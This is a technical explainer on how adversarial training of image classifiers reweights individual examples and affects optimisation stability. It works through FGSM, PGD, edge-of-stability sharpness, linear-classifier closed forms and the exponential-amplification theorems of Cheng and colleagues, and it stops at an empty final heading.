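# How adversarial training reweights individual training samples and affects optimisation stability

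## Adversarial training and the influence of one training example

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning classifier more resistant to small, deliberate changes in its inputs. An image classifier can label nearly every test picture correctly and still fail on most of them once someone shifts each pixel slightly in a well-chosen direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that such shifts take little computation to find. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the shifts raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. Training a larger network on both the original and the altered digits cut its error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, still describe adversarial training as the default approach to robustness.

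When adversarial training alters an input, it also changes how strongly that example affects the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* that a few low-confidence examples come to dominate the updates and make training oscillate. Testing that claim requires defining one example's influence and unstable training, and researchers use several definitions of each.

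### The objective and the training loop

Write θ for the parameters, x for an input, y for its true label and L for the loss, a number that rises as the model gives the true label less probability. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average loss small. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, and later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which each example counts at its worst:

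min over θ of the average over i of [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Here δᵢ is the perturbation of example i, and the perturbation budget ε is its maximum allowed size, measured by the norm ‖·‖. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε, while under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation may not exceed ε.

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so practice alternates between two steps. In the version that Shaham and colleagues wrote down, the algorithm takes a small random batch of examples, holds θ fixed and moves each input in a direction that raises its loss. It then holds the perturbed inputs fixed and moves θ one step in the direction that lowers their loss. The original inputs serve only as starting points for the attack. (Goodfellow and colleagues had instead averaged the clean and the perturbed loss, half and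 half.)

The second step holds the perturbed inputs fixed, even though a change in θ also changes which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues defend this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. If the loss is smooth in θ and a single perturbation is worst, the gradient of the maximum equals the ordinary gradient taken at that perturbation. Real networks do not quite meet these conditions, because ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, put kinks in the loss, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. The practical support therefore comes from the training curves of Mądry and colleagues, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily.

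Two attacks do most of the work in the first step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

If the loss changes almost linearly close to x, it rises most under a per-pixel budget when every pixel moves the full distance ε, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the input back to the edge of the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used 7 steps of 2 with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so an input can reach the boundary and then move along it.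 When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images, the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests, but does not prove, that other gradient-based attacks would rarely find inputs with much higher loss.

FGSM and PGD in this form are normalised attacks because the sign function discards the gradient's length, so every step has a fixed size. An ℓ2 attack that divides the gradient by its length is also normalised. An unnormalised attack moves each input by α∇ₓL, so a longer gradient produces a longer step. Cheng and colleagues derive their main result for an unnormalised attack and leave out the budget, arguing that the attacks used in training are often too weak to reach it.

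### What one example contributes to an update

With a batch of B examples and a step size η, plain gradient descent changes the parameters by

θ ← θ − (η/B) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B), where gᵢ = ∇_θ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

The vector gᵢ is the parameter gradient of example i, and it is that example's entire contribution to the update. Two large gradients that point in opposite directions can nearly cancel.

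For two classes the length splits into parts that are easy to read. Let z be the logit, the raw score that the network computes before turning it into a probability, and let y be +1 or −1. The margin m = yz is positive when the model is right, and the confidence p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) is the probability it gives the true label. The usual cross-entropy loss, which Goodfellow and colleagues write out for logistic regression, is log(1 + exp(−m)). Its derivative with respect to m is −(1−p), and the chain rule gives

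g = −(1−p) · ∇_θ m

An example with p = 0.99 has a factor of 0.01, and one with p = 0.5 has a factor of 0.5. If the margin is equally sensitive to the parameters in both cases, the uncertain example's loss gradient is fifty times as large. Ordinary cross-entropy training therefore already gives more weight to low-confidence examples, so any claim about adversarial training must concern what the attack adds to this effect.

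This favouring comes from the loss function. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on the same photographs of cars and trucks, once with squared error and once with cross-entropy. They followed a group of atypical but correctly labelled images. Under squared error, the group's gradient stayed large, even for examples the network classified confidently. Under cross-entropy, the group's gradient along the direction they were tracking shrank by orders of magnitude, while the gradient from mislabelled examples, which the network could not fit as easily, kept its strength.

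The same factor appears in the derivative with respect to the input, and here the literature invites confusion. The input gradient of the loss is

∇ₓL = −(1−p) · ∇ₓm

and ∇ₓm is, up to sign, the input gradient of the logit. Suppose the logit's input gradient has length 10 for two images, one with p = 0.99 and one with p = 0.5. The loss's input gradient then has length 0.1 for the first image and 5 for the second, though the network's score is equally sensitive to both. Low confidence alone enlarges the input gradient of the loss. In a linear classifier the logit's input gradient is the same weight vector for every example, so every difference in the length of the loss's input gradient is a difference in confidence. A finding that "low-confidence examples with large gradients" matter most therefore carries two pieces of information only if the gradient belongs to the logit, as it does in the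 theorems of Cheng and colleagues.

Normalising the gradient removes the factor 1−p from the perturbation. To first order, an FGSM step lowers the margin by ε times the L1 norm of the logit's input gradient, regardless of confidence. An unnormalised attack moves a low-confidence input further because its loss gradient is larger, so confidence affects both the perturbation and the update.

After the attack, the example's pull is −(1−p′) · ∇_θ m′, with both factors evaluated at the perturbed input. The attack normally lowers the confidence p′, which raises 1−p′. It also changes the length, and usually the direction, of the margin's parameter gradient. An example's implicit weight is the factor by which the attack scales its pull. In explicit reweighting, by contrast, the designer multiplies each loss by a chosen or learned number.

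### Three measures of gained influence

Researchers can compare an example's pull before and after the attack in at least three ways.

- The added gradient is the difference between the adversarial and the clean parameter gradient, g_adv − g_clean. Cheng and colleagues use it, and its length registers a change of direction even when the pull has grown no stronger.
- The adversarial-to-clean ratio is ‖g_adv‖ / ‖g_clean‖. It expresses the implicit weight and ignores direction.
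- The batch share is the length of one example's gradient divided by the sum of the lengths over the batch. It can fall for an example whose own pull has grown, if the others have grown more.

A small calculation shows how far apart they can be. It uses a batch of three examples and an attack that lowers every margin by 2. It assumes that the margin's parameter gradient keeps the same direction and a length of 1, so that only the factor 1−p changes.

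| Clean confidence p | Margin, clean → attacked | Pull, clean → attacked | Added gradient | Ratio | Batch share, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.993 | 5 → 3 | 0.007 → 0.047 | 0.041 | 7.1 | 0.5% → 2.7% |
| 0.731 | 1 → −1 | 0.269 → 0.731 | 0.462 | 2.7 | 22% → 41% |
| 0.047 | −3 → −5 | 0.953 → 0.993 | 0.041 | 1.04 | 78% → 56% |

The attack increases the gradient most in relative terms for the example the model classified most confidently, and most in absolute terms for the one near the decision boundary. The badly misclassified example still has the largest share of the batch gradient after the attack, but it is the only one whose share shrinks. Whether adversarial training amplifies low-confidence examples in this batch therefore depends on the measure.

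Gradient length is also a poor indicator of whether pulls on the parameters accumulate. Kwag and colleagues come closest to measuring a share of the update that takes direction into account. They square the component of a group's average gradient along the one parameter direction in which training oscillates. This quantity was an order of magnitude smaller when they displaced a group of images by equal distances in random directions than when they displaced them in a common direction. Their experiments used ordinary rather than adversarial training, but any claim that a few examples steer the parameters should also take direction into account.

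### Sharpness and the 2/step-size threshold

Curvature links influence to oscillation. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss along its most steeply curved direction. It equals the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters.

The simplest case has one parameter w and the loss ½Sw², where S is the sharpness. The gradient is Sw, so a step of gradient descent with step size η turns w into (1 − ηS)w. When S is between 1/η and 2/η, the multiplier is between −1 and 0, so w crosses the minimum at every step but gets closer to it. Once S exceeds 2/η, the multiplier is below −1 and w moves further away at every step. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two directions, of curvature 20 and 1. At a step size of 0.09, the multiplier in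 the steep direction is −0.8, and a starting error of 1 becomes −0.8, 0.64, −0.51. At 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2, and the error becomes −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 and exceeds 38 after twenty steps. The shallow direction converges in both runs, so one steep direction is enough to make the whole process diverge.

Neural networks follow the quadratic approximation only up to a point. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian et al., 2024) describes a typical run with η = 0.01, for which the sharpness threshold 2/η is 200. Sharpness climbed until it crossed the threshold at about step 2,900. The parameters then began to oscillate along the direction of highest curvature, the oscillations grew, and the loss rose. Sharpness then dropped below 200, the oscillations died down, and the cycle started again. Sharpness drops because of third-order terms that a quadratic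 leaves out, which cause oscillation along this direction to lower the curvature there. Over the long run the loss kept falling. This regime, in which sharpness hovers around 2/η, is called the edge of stability. Such oscillation is normal in full-batch training, and step sizes small enough to avoid it make training slower.

The examples with the largest gradients need not be the ones that sharpen the loss most. The second derivative of the two-class loss with respect to the logit, the logit curvature H_z, equals p(1−p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. An example with p = 0.01 therefore has a gradient factor of 0.99 but a logit curvature of only 0.0099. A theory that dominant examples lead to oscillation has to explain how they do so despite this difference. For ordinary training, *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural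 Network Optimization* (2023) conjectures that pairs of outlier groups pull in opposite directions, the network settles into a narrow valley that balances them, and growing oscillations then upset the balance.

In adversarial training, the perturbed inputs depend on the parameters θ, so a full second derivative for measuring sharpness would have to pass through the attack. Because that takes too much computation, Feng and Paudice follow the standard practice of holding the perturbed inputs fixed. Their sharpness measurement therefore leaves out how the attack changes with the parameters.

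Another complication is that almost everyone trains on mini-batches, each with its own gradient and curvature. According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), full-batch sharpness need not settle near 2/η in mini-batch training, and a persistently oscillating loss does not by itself show that curvature is the limiting factor. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) credits Andreyev and Beneventano with finding that batch sharpness, the average curvature of a mini-batch's loss along that mini-batch's own gradient, does settle near 2/η. A full-batch sharpness below 2/η is therefore weak evidence that mini-batch training is stable.

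### What "stability" can mean

Most theorems about stability concern its weakest sense, convergence, in which the loss approaches its lowest value or the gradients shrink towards zero. Oscillation of the parameters is a separate property, because at the edge of stability they swing back and forth while the loss falls over the long run.

Collapse is the most damaging outcome, and the training loss may not reveal it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM inputs with ε = 8. It correctly classified 87.4% of clean test images, 90.9% of those perturbed with FGSM, and 0.0% of those perturbed with seven steps of PGD. The model had fitted the narrow set of perturbations that one-step attacks produce. Researchers use the term catastrophic overfitting for a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during one-step training. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues,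 2024) lists it among the field's four main challenges. Training against PGD can collapse in another way. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD predicted one fixed class for every input, although the same networks learned accurate classifiers from clean data.

Shaham and colleagues use "local stability" in yet another sense, to mean that small changes to a trained network's input cause only small changes in its output. Adversarial training aims to produce this property, but the property doesn't measure how smoothly the training went.

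## Linear classifiers: the weights calculated exactly

For logistic regression, the inner maximisation has an exact solution, so each example's implicit weight can be calculated exactly. The logit is z = w·x + b, and the margin is m = yz.

### The adversarial loss in closed form

Suppose the attack may move each coordinate by at most ε. Moving coordinate j by δⱼ changes the margin by y·wⱼ·δⱼ, so the most damaging choice is δⱼ = −ε·y·sign(wⱼ), which lowers the margin by ε|wⱼ|. Over all coordinates, the margin falls by

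s = ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

Neither x nor y appears in s. Every example loses the same amount of margin, however confident the classifier was. The loss depends on the input only through the margin, so the adversarial loss is

L_adv = log(1 + exp(s − m))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this form and noted that FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation in this case. Their printed formula also multiplies the shift by the label, which gives the shift the wrong sign when y = −1. Feng and Paudice print the version above. Under an ℓ2 budget, the shift is ε‖w‖₂ instead.

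The shift s can be large. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits perturbed with ε = 0.25. Because FGSM is exact here, s must have exceeded the margin of about 99% of the digits.

Differentiating the adversarial loss with respect to w gives the example's parameter gradient:

g = −σ(s − m) · (yx − ε·sign(w)), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a))

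Without an attack, the gradient is −σ(−m)·yx, where σ(−m) is the factor 1−p from the previous section. The attack replaces that factor with σ(s − m) and subtracts the same vector, ε·sign(w), from every example's yx.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) fixes the norm of w at 1, because rescaling w doesn't change the classifier's decisions. The shift is then ε, and the ε·sign(w) term drops out of the gradient. This is harmless when comparing examples at one moment, but the norm of w changes during training, and s changes with it.

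### What a common shift does to the factors

The table gives the factor σ(s − m) for three margins and several shifts. The entries and the figures derived from them below are calculations from the formula, not measurements from any paper.

| Margin m | No attack | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

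When s = 2, the factor of the confident example, at margin 4, increases 6.6-fold, from 0.018 to 0.119. The factor of the example on the decision boundary, at margin 0, increases 1.8-fold, from 0.50 to 0.88. The boundary example's factor increases more in absolute terms (0.38 against 0.10), but its ratio to the confident example's factor falls from about 28 to 7.4. In this model, adversarial training makes the factors more equal in relative terms.

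The pattern holds for any shift. The ratio of the attacked to the clean factor is (1 + exp(m)) / (1 + exp(m − s)), which rises with the margin from 1 for badly misclassified examples towards exp(s) for very confident ones. With s = 2, the upper limit is 7.4. The absolute increase in the factor is largest at m = s/2, where the model classifies the example correctly but by less than the shift.

At s = 2, both examples have a logit curvature p′(1−p′) of 0.105. This is up from 0.018 for the confident example but down from 0.25 for the boundary example, even though the attack raises the boundary example's factor. Liu and colleagues prove that, with the norm of w fixed, a larger ε increases the curvature of the loss in every direction as long as every example stays correctly classified under attack. Their result doesn't apply here because the boundary example is misclassified under attack.

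The second change, the subtracted ε·sign(w), affects the length of the weight vector. If we leave out b, the component of an example's pull along w is proportional to σ(s − m)·(m − s). At s = 2 this is +0.24 for the confident example and −1.76 for the boundary example, whose pull has no component along w in clean training. Any example whose margin is smaller than the shift therefore pulls the weights towards zero. If no choice of w gives any example a margin larger than the shift, every example pulls them towards zero. For linear classifiers with three or more classes, Liu and colleagues prove that a large enough budget makes zero weights optimal, so the optimal classifier gives the same output for every input.

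Shrinking the weights in this way resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss and so λ·sign(w) to the gradient. Adversarial training instead adds ε·sign(w) multiplied by the average of σ(s − m) over the examples. That average shrinks as the margins grow beyond the shift, while λ stays constant. Goodfellow and colleagues drew the same contrast and observed its effect on MNIST, where adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but an ℓ1 decay coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at more than 5% training error.

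### Networks that are locally linear

A ReLU network is linear in its input as long as the same units stay active. If the perturbation is too small to switch any unit on or off, the calculation above carries over with one change. The logit's input gradient takes the place of w, and it differs from one example to the next. Example i now has its own shift:

sᵢ = ε‖∇ₓz(xᵢ)‖₁

The factor for example i is σ(sᵢ − mᵢ), where mᵢ − sᵢ is the example's robust margin, the margin that remains after the worst allowed perturbation.

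Two examples with margin 4 both have a clean factor of 0.018. If one has a shift of 1 and the other a shift of 4, their factors under attack are 0.047 and 0.50, a tenfold difference even though the model was equally confident on both clean inputs. The second example now has the same factor as an example with margin 1 and shift 1, whose clean factor was fifteen times larger. A large input gradient of the logit can therefore move a confident example into the group that dominates the update.

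Whether this happens in practice depends on how margins and input gradients vary together, which the formula does not determine. For example, doubling the last layer's weights doubles both. The calculation applies only to normalised attacks, so it does not cover the unnormalised attacks in the theorems of Cheng and colleagues.

### The gradient-penalty approximation

Many papers describe the same effect as a penalty on the gradient. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by approximately ε times the norm of its input gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general statement:

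L_adv ≈ L + ε‖∇ₓL‖

The penalty's norm is the dual of the norm that limits the attack, so a per-pixel budget gives the ℓ1 norm. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the clean and perturbed losses, which gives the penalty a weight of ε/2. With an ℓ2 budget, the penalty is double backpropagation, a regulariser that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991.

For two classes, the penalty equals (1−p)·s, which is nearly zero for examples the model classifies confidently. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) cites an early warning that such a penalty does little once the classification is good, and instead penalises the gradient of each network output.

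*Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) uses the expansion to argue that a single ε raises the loss of some examples more than others. It combines this with a lemma that a higher loss always goes with a larger input gradient. The lemma holds in logistic regression, because all examples share one logit gradient, but it can fail in a network. For instance, an example with margin 4 and a logit gradient of norm 100 has a loss gradient of norm 1.8. An example with margin 0 and a logit gradient of norm 2 has a loss almost forty times as high, but its loss gradient has norm 1.

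The expansion is accurate only when the shift s is well below 1. At margin 4, it gives a loss of 0.0217 for s = 0.2, close to the exact value of 0.0221, but for s = 2 it gives 0.054 when the exact value is 0.127. A small ε does not guarantee a small s, because s also depends on the logit's gradient, which can be large.

The error matters more for the implicit weights than for the loss. Differentiating the approximate loss with respect to the margin, with s held fixed, gives a factor of (1−p)(1 + s·p). At s = 2, this is 0.053 for the example at margin 4, less than half the exact value of 0.119. For the example at margin 0 it is 1.0, although the exact factor is 0.88 and can never reach 1. The approximation therefore gives the boundary example 19 times the weight of the other, when the exact ratio is 7.4. Calculating implicit weights from the gradient penalty will overstate how far low-confidence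 examples dominate.

Networks have a further source of error, because a larger perturbation switches units on and off and so changes the gradient along the way. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate for perturbations of finite size. To test the first-order approximation, they trained convolutional networks of one architecture on CIFAR-10, using either gradient penalties, one-step attacks or PGD. The methods gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, which suggests that first-order effects explain most of the vulnerability they measured. But they measured it with perturbations of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. They also compared averages over images, and an average can fit well even when the approximation is inaccurate for individual examples.

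### Which examples decide the final direction

So far the weights w have stood still. Over a long training run they grow, and their growth concentrates influence in a few examples.

Suppose some w gives every training example a positive robust margin, so that the data remain separable under attack. Multiplying this w by a number a > 1 multiplies both the shift and every margin by a. All the robust margins then grow and the loss falls. No finite w therefore minimises the loss, so w grows without limit and only its direction can converge.

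Two examples with robust margins 1 and 2 have factors of 0.27 and 0.12, a ratio of 2.3. When the weight vector is five times as long, the robust margins are 5 and 10 and the ratio is about 150. At ten times the original length, the ratio is about 22,000. Every factor approaches zero, but the factor for the example with the smallest robust margin shrinks most slowly, so that example contributes almost all of the remaining gradient. Since w is the sum of all past pulls, its direction ends up depending only on the examples with the smallest robust margin.

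Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, identify this limit for a linear classifier without a constant term. For a per-pixel budget, it is the direction of the w that solves

minimise ½‖w‖₂² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ ε‖w‖₁ + 1 for every i

This is a support vector machine (a classifier that keeps the nearest examples as far from the boundary as possible) that measures distance after the attack. At the solution, w is a weighted sum of the attacked examples yᵢxᵢ − ε·sign(w), and only examples that meet their constraint with equality can have positive weight. Feng and Paudice extend the result to any constant step size.

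A two-example dataset from Feng and Paudice shows the mechanism. The examples, at (½, ¼) and (½, ½), both have the label +1, and ε is ¼. After one step from zero, both entries of w are positive, so the attack moves the inputs to (¼, 0) and (¼, ¼). The robust margins are then w₁/4 and (w₁ + w₂)/4. Only the example at (½, ½) increases w₂, and each increase raises that example's margin and reduces its next contribution to w₂. The direction of w turns towards (1, 0), the direction of the other example's perturbed input. Clean training would converge to the direction of (½, ¼), about 27 degrees away.

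Training can take a very long time to approach the limit. In this example, the remaining error in direction shrinks like ln ln t / ln t, where t is the number of steps, and that expression still equals 0.19 after a million steps. The limit therefore describes which training examples eventually have influence, but others may still have some at any realistic stopping time.

Reweighting does not always change which classifier training converges to. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the attack reduces every sample's margin by exactly ε for any w of length 1, so the direction that maximises the smallest margin stays the same. Li and colleagues prove that adversarial and clean training then converge to the same classifier, even though the attack changes the samples' weighting factors during training. The attack can also change how quickly training reaches a large margin. According to *Convergence and Margin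 of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019), adversarial training needs only polynomially many steps, where clean gradient descent may need exponentially many.

### What fixed explicit weights can change

Explicit reweighting multiplies an example's loss, and hence its pull, by a number q. Late in training, the factor of an example with robust margin r is close to exp(−r), and

q · exp(−r) = exp(−(r − ln q))

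Giving a sample a weight of q therefore has the same effect as lowering its robust margin by ln q. For q = 256 this is about 5.5, which is large when margins are around 5 but negligible when they are around 500. The attack also lowers the margin, but by ε‖w‖₁, which grows in proportion to the size of w and so never becomes negligible. This is why an ℓ∞ attack can change the final direction of w, while a fixed positive sample weight cannot.

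Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, looked for this fading in real networks under ordinary training. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights between 256:1 and 1:256. Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set), they found no clear relation between the weights and the number of dog labels. Models with different weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, compared with 78% for models that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison somewhat overstates the agreement between the weighted models, because each of their predictions was a majority vote over nine runs.

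Several of their findings limit the conclusion:

- The fading is slow. When they fine-tuned the language model BERT, the share of sentence pairs it labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to stabilise under extreme weights, and practitioners usually stop after three or four.
- ℓ2 regularisation, which stops the weights from growing without limit, preserved some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and puts no such limit on the weights, did not.
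- Leaving out part of one class changed the predictions lastingly, and reweighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change.

The last result fits the theory, since dropping an example can remove one that determines the boundary, whereas a small positive weight keeps that example in the training set.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later confirmed the linear case in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proving that the limiting direction does not depend on the sample weights. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends this result to weights that change during training, under an assumption about how they behave. It also explains that the proof doesn't carry over to wide networks with this loss because the gap between such a network and its linear approximation grows without bound.

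The result depends on the exponential tail of the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that the limit depends on the weights if the loss instead falls off like a power of the margin. Multiplying such a loss by q is equivalent to rescaling the margin by a constant factor, whose effect doesn't fade as the margins grow.

Li and colleagues show, for the closely related exponential loss, that once the budget ε exceeds the largest margin any linear classifier can achieve on the data, the adversarial loss has a single finite minimiser. The classifier's weights then stop growing at the point where the examples' weighted gradients sum to zero, and changing the explicit example weights generally moves that point.

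## ReLU networks: the derivation of exponential amplification

The calculation for linear classifiers covers normalised attacks, whereas Cheng and colleagues start from an unnormalised attack on a ReLU network. Its longer steps reach points where the loss gradient is even larger. In their derivation, this feedback makes a sample's influence grow exponentially with attack strength.

Cheng and colleagues posted the paper in May 2022 and had not revised it by April 2024. By then the same five researchers had published a peer-reviewed successor, *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). There they describe the theory more cautiously, as an approximate account of a multi-step attack in a simple setting. In the abstract, they still attribute exponentially growing influence to examples with large gradients, but they no longer mention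 unconfident examples.

### The perturbation as compound growth

The 2022 derivation assumes that the attack does not change the network's gating states, meaning that no ReLU unit switches on or off. The logit z is then linear in the input, with a constant gradient ∇ₓz. Cheng and colleagues make this assumption because real changes in gating states are too chaotic to analyse.

The loss is still curved because cross-entropy is a nonlinear function of the linear logit. After a displacement δ, the loss's input gradient is approximately ∇ₓL + H_xδ, where H_x is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. Each step of an unnormalised attack with step size α adds α times the current gradient to δ, which multiplies the gradient by I + αH_x, where I is the identity matrix.

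Now split the initial gradient into components γᵢ along the eigenvectors vᵢ of H_x, with eigenvalues λᵢ. Each step multiplies component i by 1 + αλᵢ, much as interest compounds on a deposit. Theorem 1 adds up K such steps:

δ = Σᵢ [((1 + αλᵢ)^K − 1) / λᵢ] · γᵢvᵢ

Theorem 2 takes the limit where the number of steps K goes to infinity and the step size α goes to zero, while the total strength β = αK stays fixed. The factor (1 + αλᵢ)^K then becomes exp(βλᵢ). With 100 steps of size 0.02, a setting from the paper's tests, β is 2. A gradient component with eigenvalue 1 grows 7.2-fold (7.4-fold in the limit), while one with eigenvalue 0.1 grows only 1.2-fold. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a stronger attack concentrates on fewer eigenvectors.

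With the gates frozen, there are few eigenvectors to choose from. For two classes, the input Hessian is

H_x = H_z · (∇ₓz)(∇ₓz)ᵀ

where H_z = p(1−p) is the logit curvature. This matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, λ = H_z‖∇ₓz‖², and the loss gradient already points along its eigenvector. The attack moves in a straight line, and only its speed changes. For the ten digit classes of MNIST, at most nine of the 784 input directions can have a nonzero eigenvalue.

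Theorems 3 to 5 all use the two-class case. Cheng and colleagues justify this with a second assumption, that the runner-up class scores far higher than the remaining ones. The problem then reduces to the top two classes, and z is the difference between their scores.

### From the perturbation to the training update

The single eigenvalue, multiplied by the attack strength, is the amplification exponent:

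A = β · H_z · ‖∇ₓz‖²

To see how it enters the parameter update, take a linear layer with weights W and output h. Its parameter gradient on a clean example is an outer product, x·g_hᵀ, where g_h is the derivative of the loss with respect to h. The attack changes both parts. The input x becomes x + δ, and according to the appendix g_h becomes exp(A)·g_h. Combining the two gives

g_adv = exp(A) · (x + δ) · g_hᵀ

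Theorems 3 and 4 follow from this expression, although neither concerns the length of g_adv. They describe how one update changes the logit's input gradient, measured along that gradient's own direction. A negative value means that the update shortens the gradient and makes the logit less sensitive to the input. If R_clean is this effect for a clean update with learning rate η, Theorem 4 gives the effect of an adversarial update:

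R_adv = exp(A) · R_clean − η‖∇_h z‖² · ((1−p)/p) · (exp(2A) − exp(A))

The paper writes (1−p)/p as g_z²/H_z, where g_z is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit and |g_z| = 1−p. Theorem 3 subtracts the clean effect from both sides, so its first coefficient is exp(A) − 1.

The first term magnifies the change that clean training would make to the logit's gradient, in either direction. The second term always shortens the gradient, which is desirable in a defence. Because both terms grow exponentially with A, Cheng and colleagues conclude that adversarial training strengthens the influence of a few unconfident examples with a large H_z and a large logit gradient.

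The exponent singles out "unconfident" examples, meaning only those near the decision boundary. Because the logit curvature is the same at p = 0.02 as at p = 0.98, examples that the network confidently misclassifies get no special weight.

The derivation takes two algebraic shortcuts. In the appendix, W stands for the product of all the layers up to the one under study, and the proof differentiates with respect to that product as if training could adjust it freely. This is exact only for the first layer. The proof also assumes that WᵀW has an inverse, which fails when fewer units are active in an earlier layer than there are outputs in h. This second shortcut is harmless because, in the two-class case, the change in g_h depends only on the change in the logit, so the result follows without the inverse.

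### A worked example

Suppose β is 2 and the logit's input gradient has length 2, so β‖∇ₓz‖² = 8. For an example on the decision boundary, with p = 0.5, H_z is 0.25 and A is 2, so the predicted amplification exp(A) is 7.4. For an example with p = 0.98, H_z is 0.0196 and A is 0.157, so exp(A) is 1.17.

Doubling the length of the logit's gradient for both examples raises β‖∇ₓz‖² to 32 and quadruples both exponents, because the exponent contains the squared length. The predicted amplification rises to about 2,980 for the boundary example and 1.87 for the confident one, so the ratio between them grows from 6.3 to about 1,600. At such ratios, a single example could dominate an entire batch.

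### The ceiling on amplification

The factor exp(A) multiplies the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit, whose absolute value, 1−p, can never exceed 1. The attack can therefore enlarge it by at most a factor of

1 / (1−p)

For the boundary example this ceiling is 2, far below the predicted 7.4 and 2,980. For the example with p = 0.98 the ceiling is 50. The formula predicts the most growth for the boundary example, even though its ceiling is the lowest.

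The discrepancy arises because the derivation keeps the logit curvature H_z at its initial value. Once the attack pushes the boundary example to the wrong side, its curvature falls towards zero and the growth stops. For the confident example, curvature rises as the attack lowers its confidence, so growth is faster than predicted.

For a linear logit and infinitesimal steps, no approximation is necessary. The attack lowers the margin m at a rate of (1−p)‖∇ₓz‖² per unit of strength, and the final margin m′ satisfies

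m′ + exp(m′) = m + exp(m) − β‖∇ₓz‖²

The table compares the exact solution with the approximation in Theorem 2. The exact figures are calculations from this equation, not results from the paper.

| β‖∇ₓz‖² | Clean confidence p | Growth of the loss derivative: approximate | Exact | Fall in margin: approximate | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 0.173 | 0.174 |
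| 32 | 0.5 | 2,981 | 2.0 | 5,960 | 31 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 1.87 | 2.63 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The approximation works well for the confident example under the weaker attack and fails badly for the boundary example under either attack. After the doubling, the order reverses, with the confident example's loss derivative growing 2.6-fold and the boundary example's 2.0-fold. In relative terms, a strong unnormalised attack amplifies confident examples more, as a normalised attack does in the linear calculation.

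When Cheng and colleagues tested their theorems on trained networks, they recognised that the exponent changes during an attack. They replaced A with Â, the sum of αH_z‖∇ₓz‖² over the attack steps, recalculating H_z and the gradient at each step. For two classes and small steps, exp(Â) equals the factor by which the loss derivative grows, so  cannot exceed −ln(1−p), which is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 3.9 at p = 0.98. In that setting, only an example that the network initially classified with confidence can have a large Â. This affects the paper's measurements of which examples dominate training, because they rank examples by Â.

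### Growth that comes from the size of the perturbation

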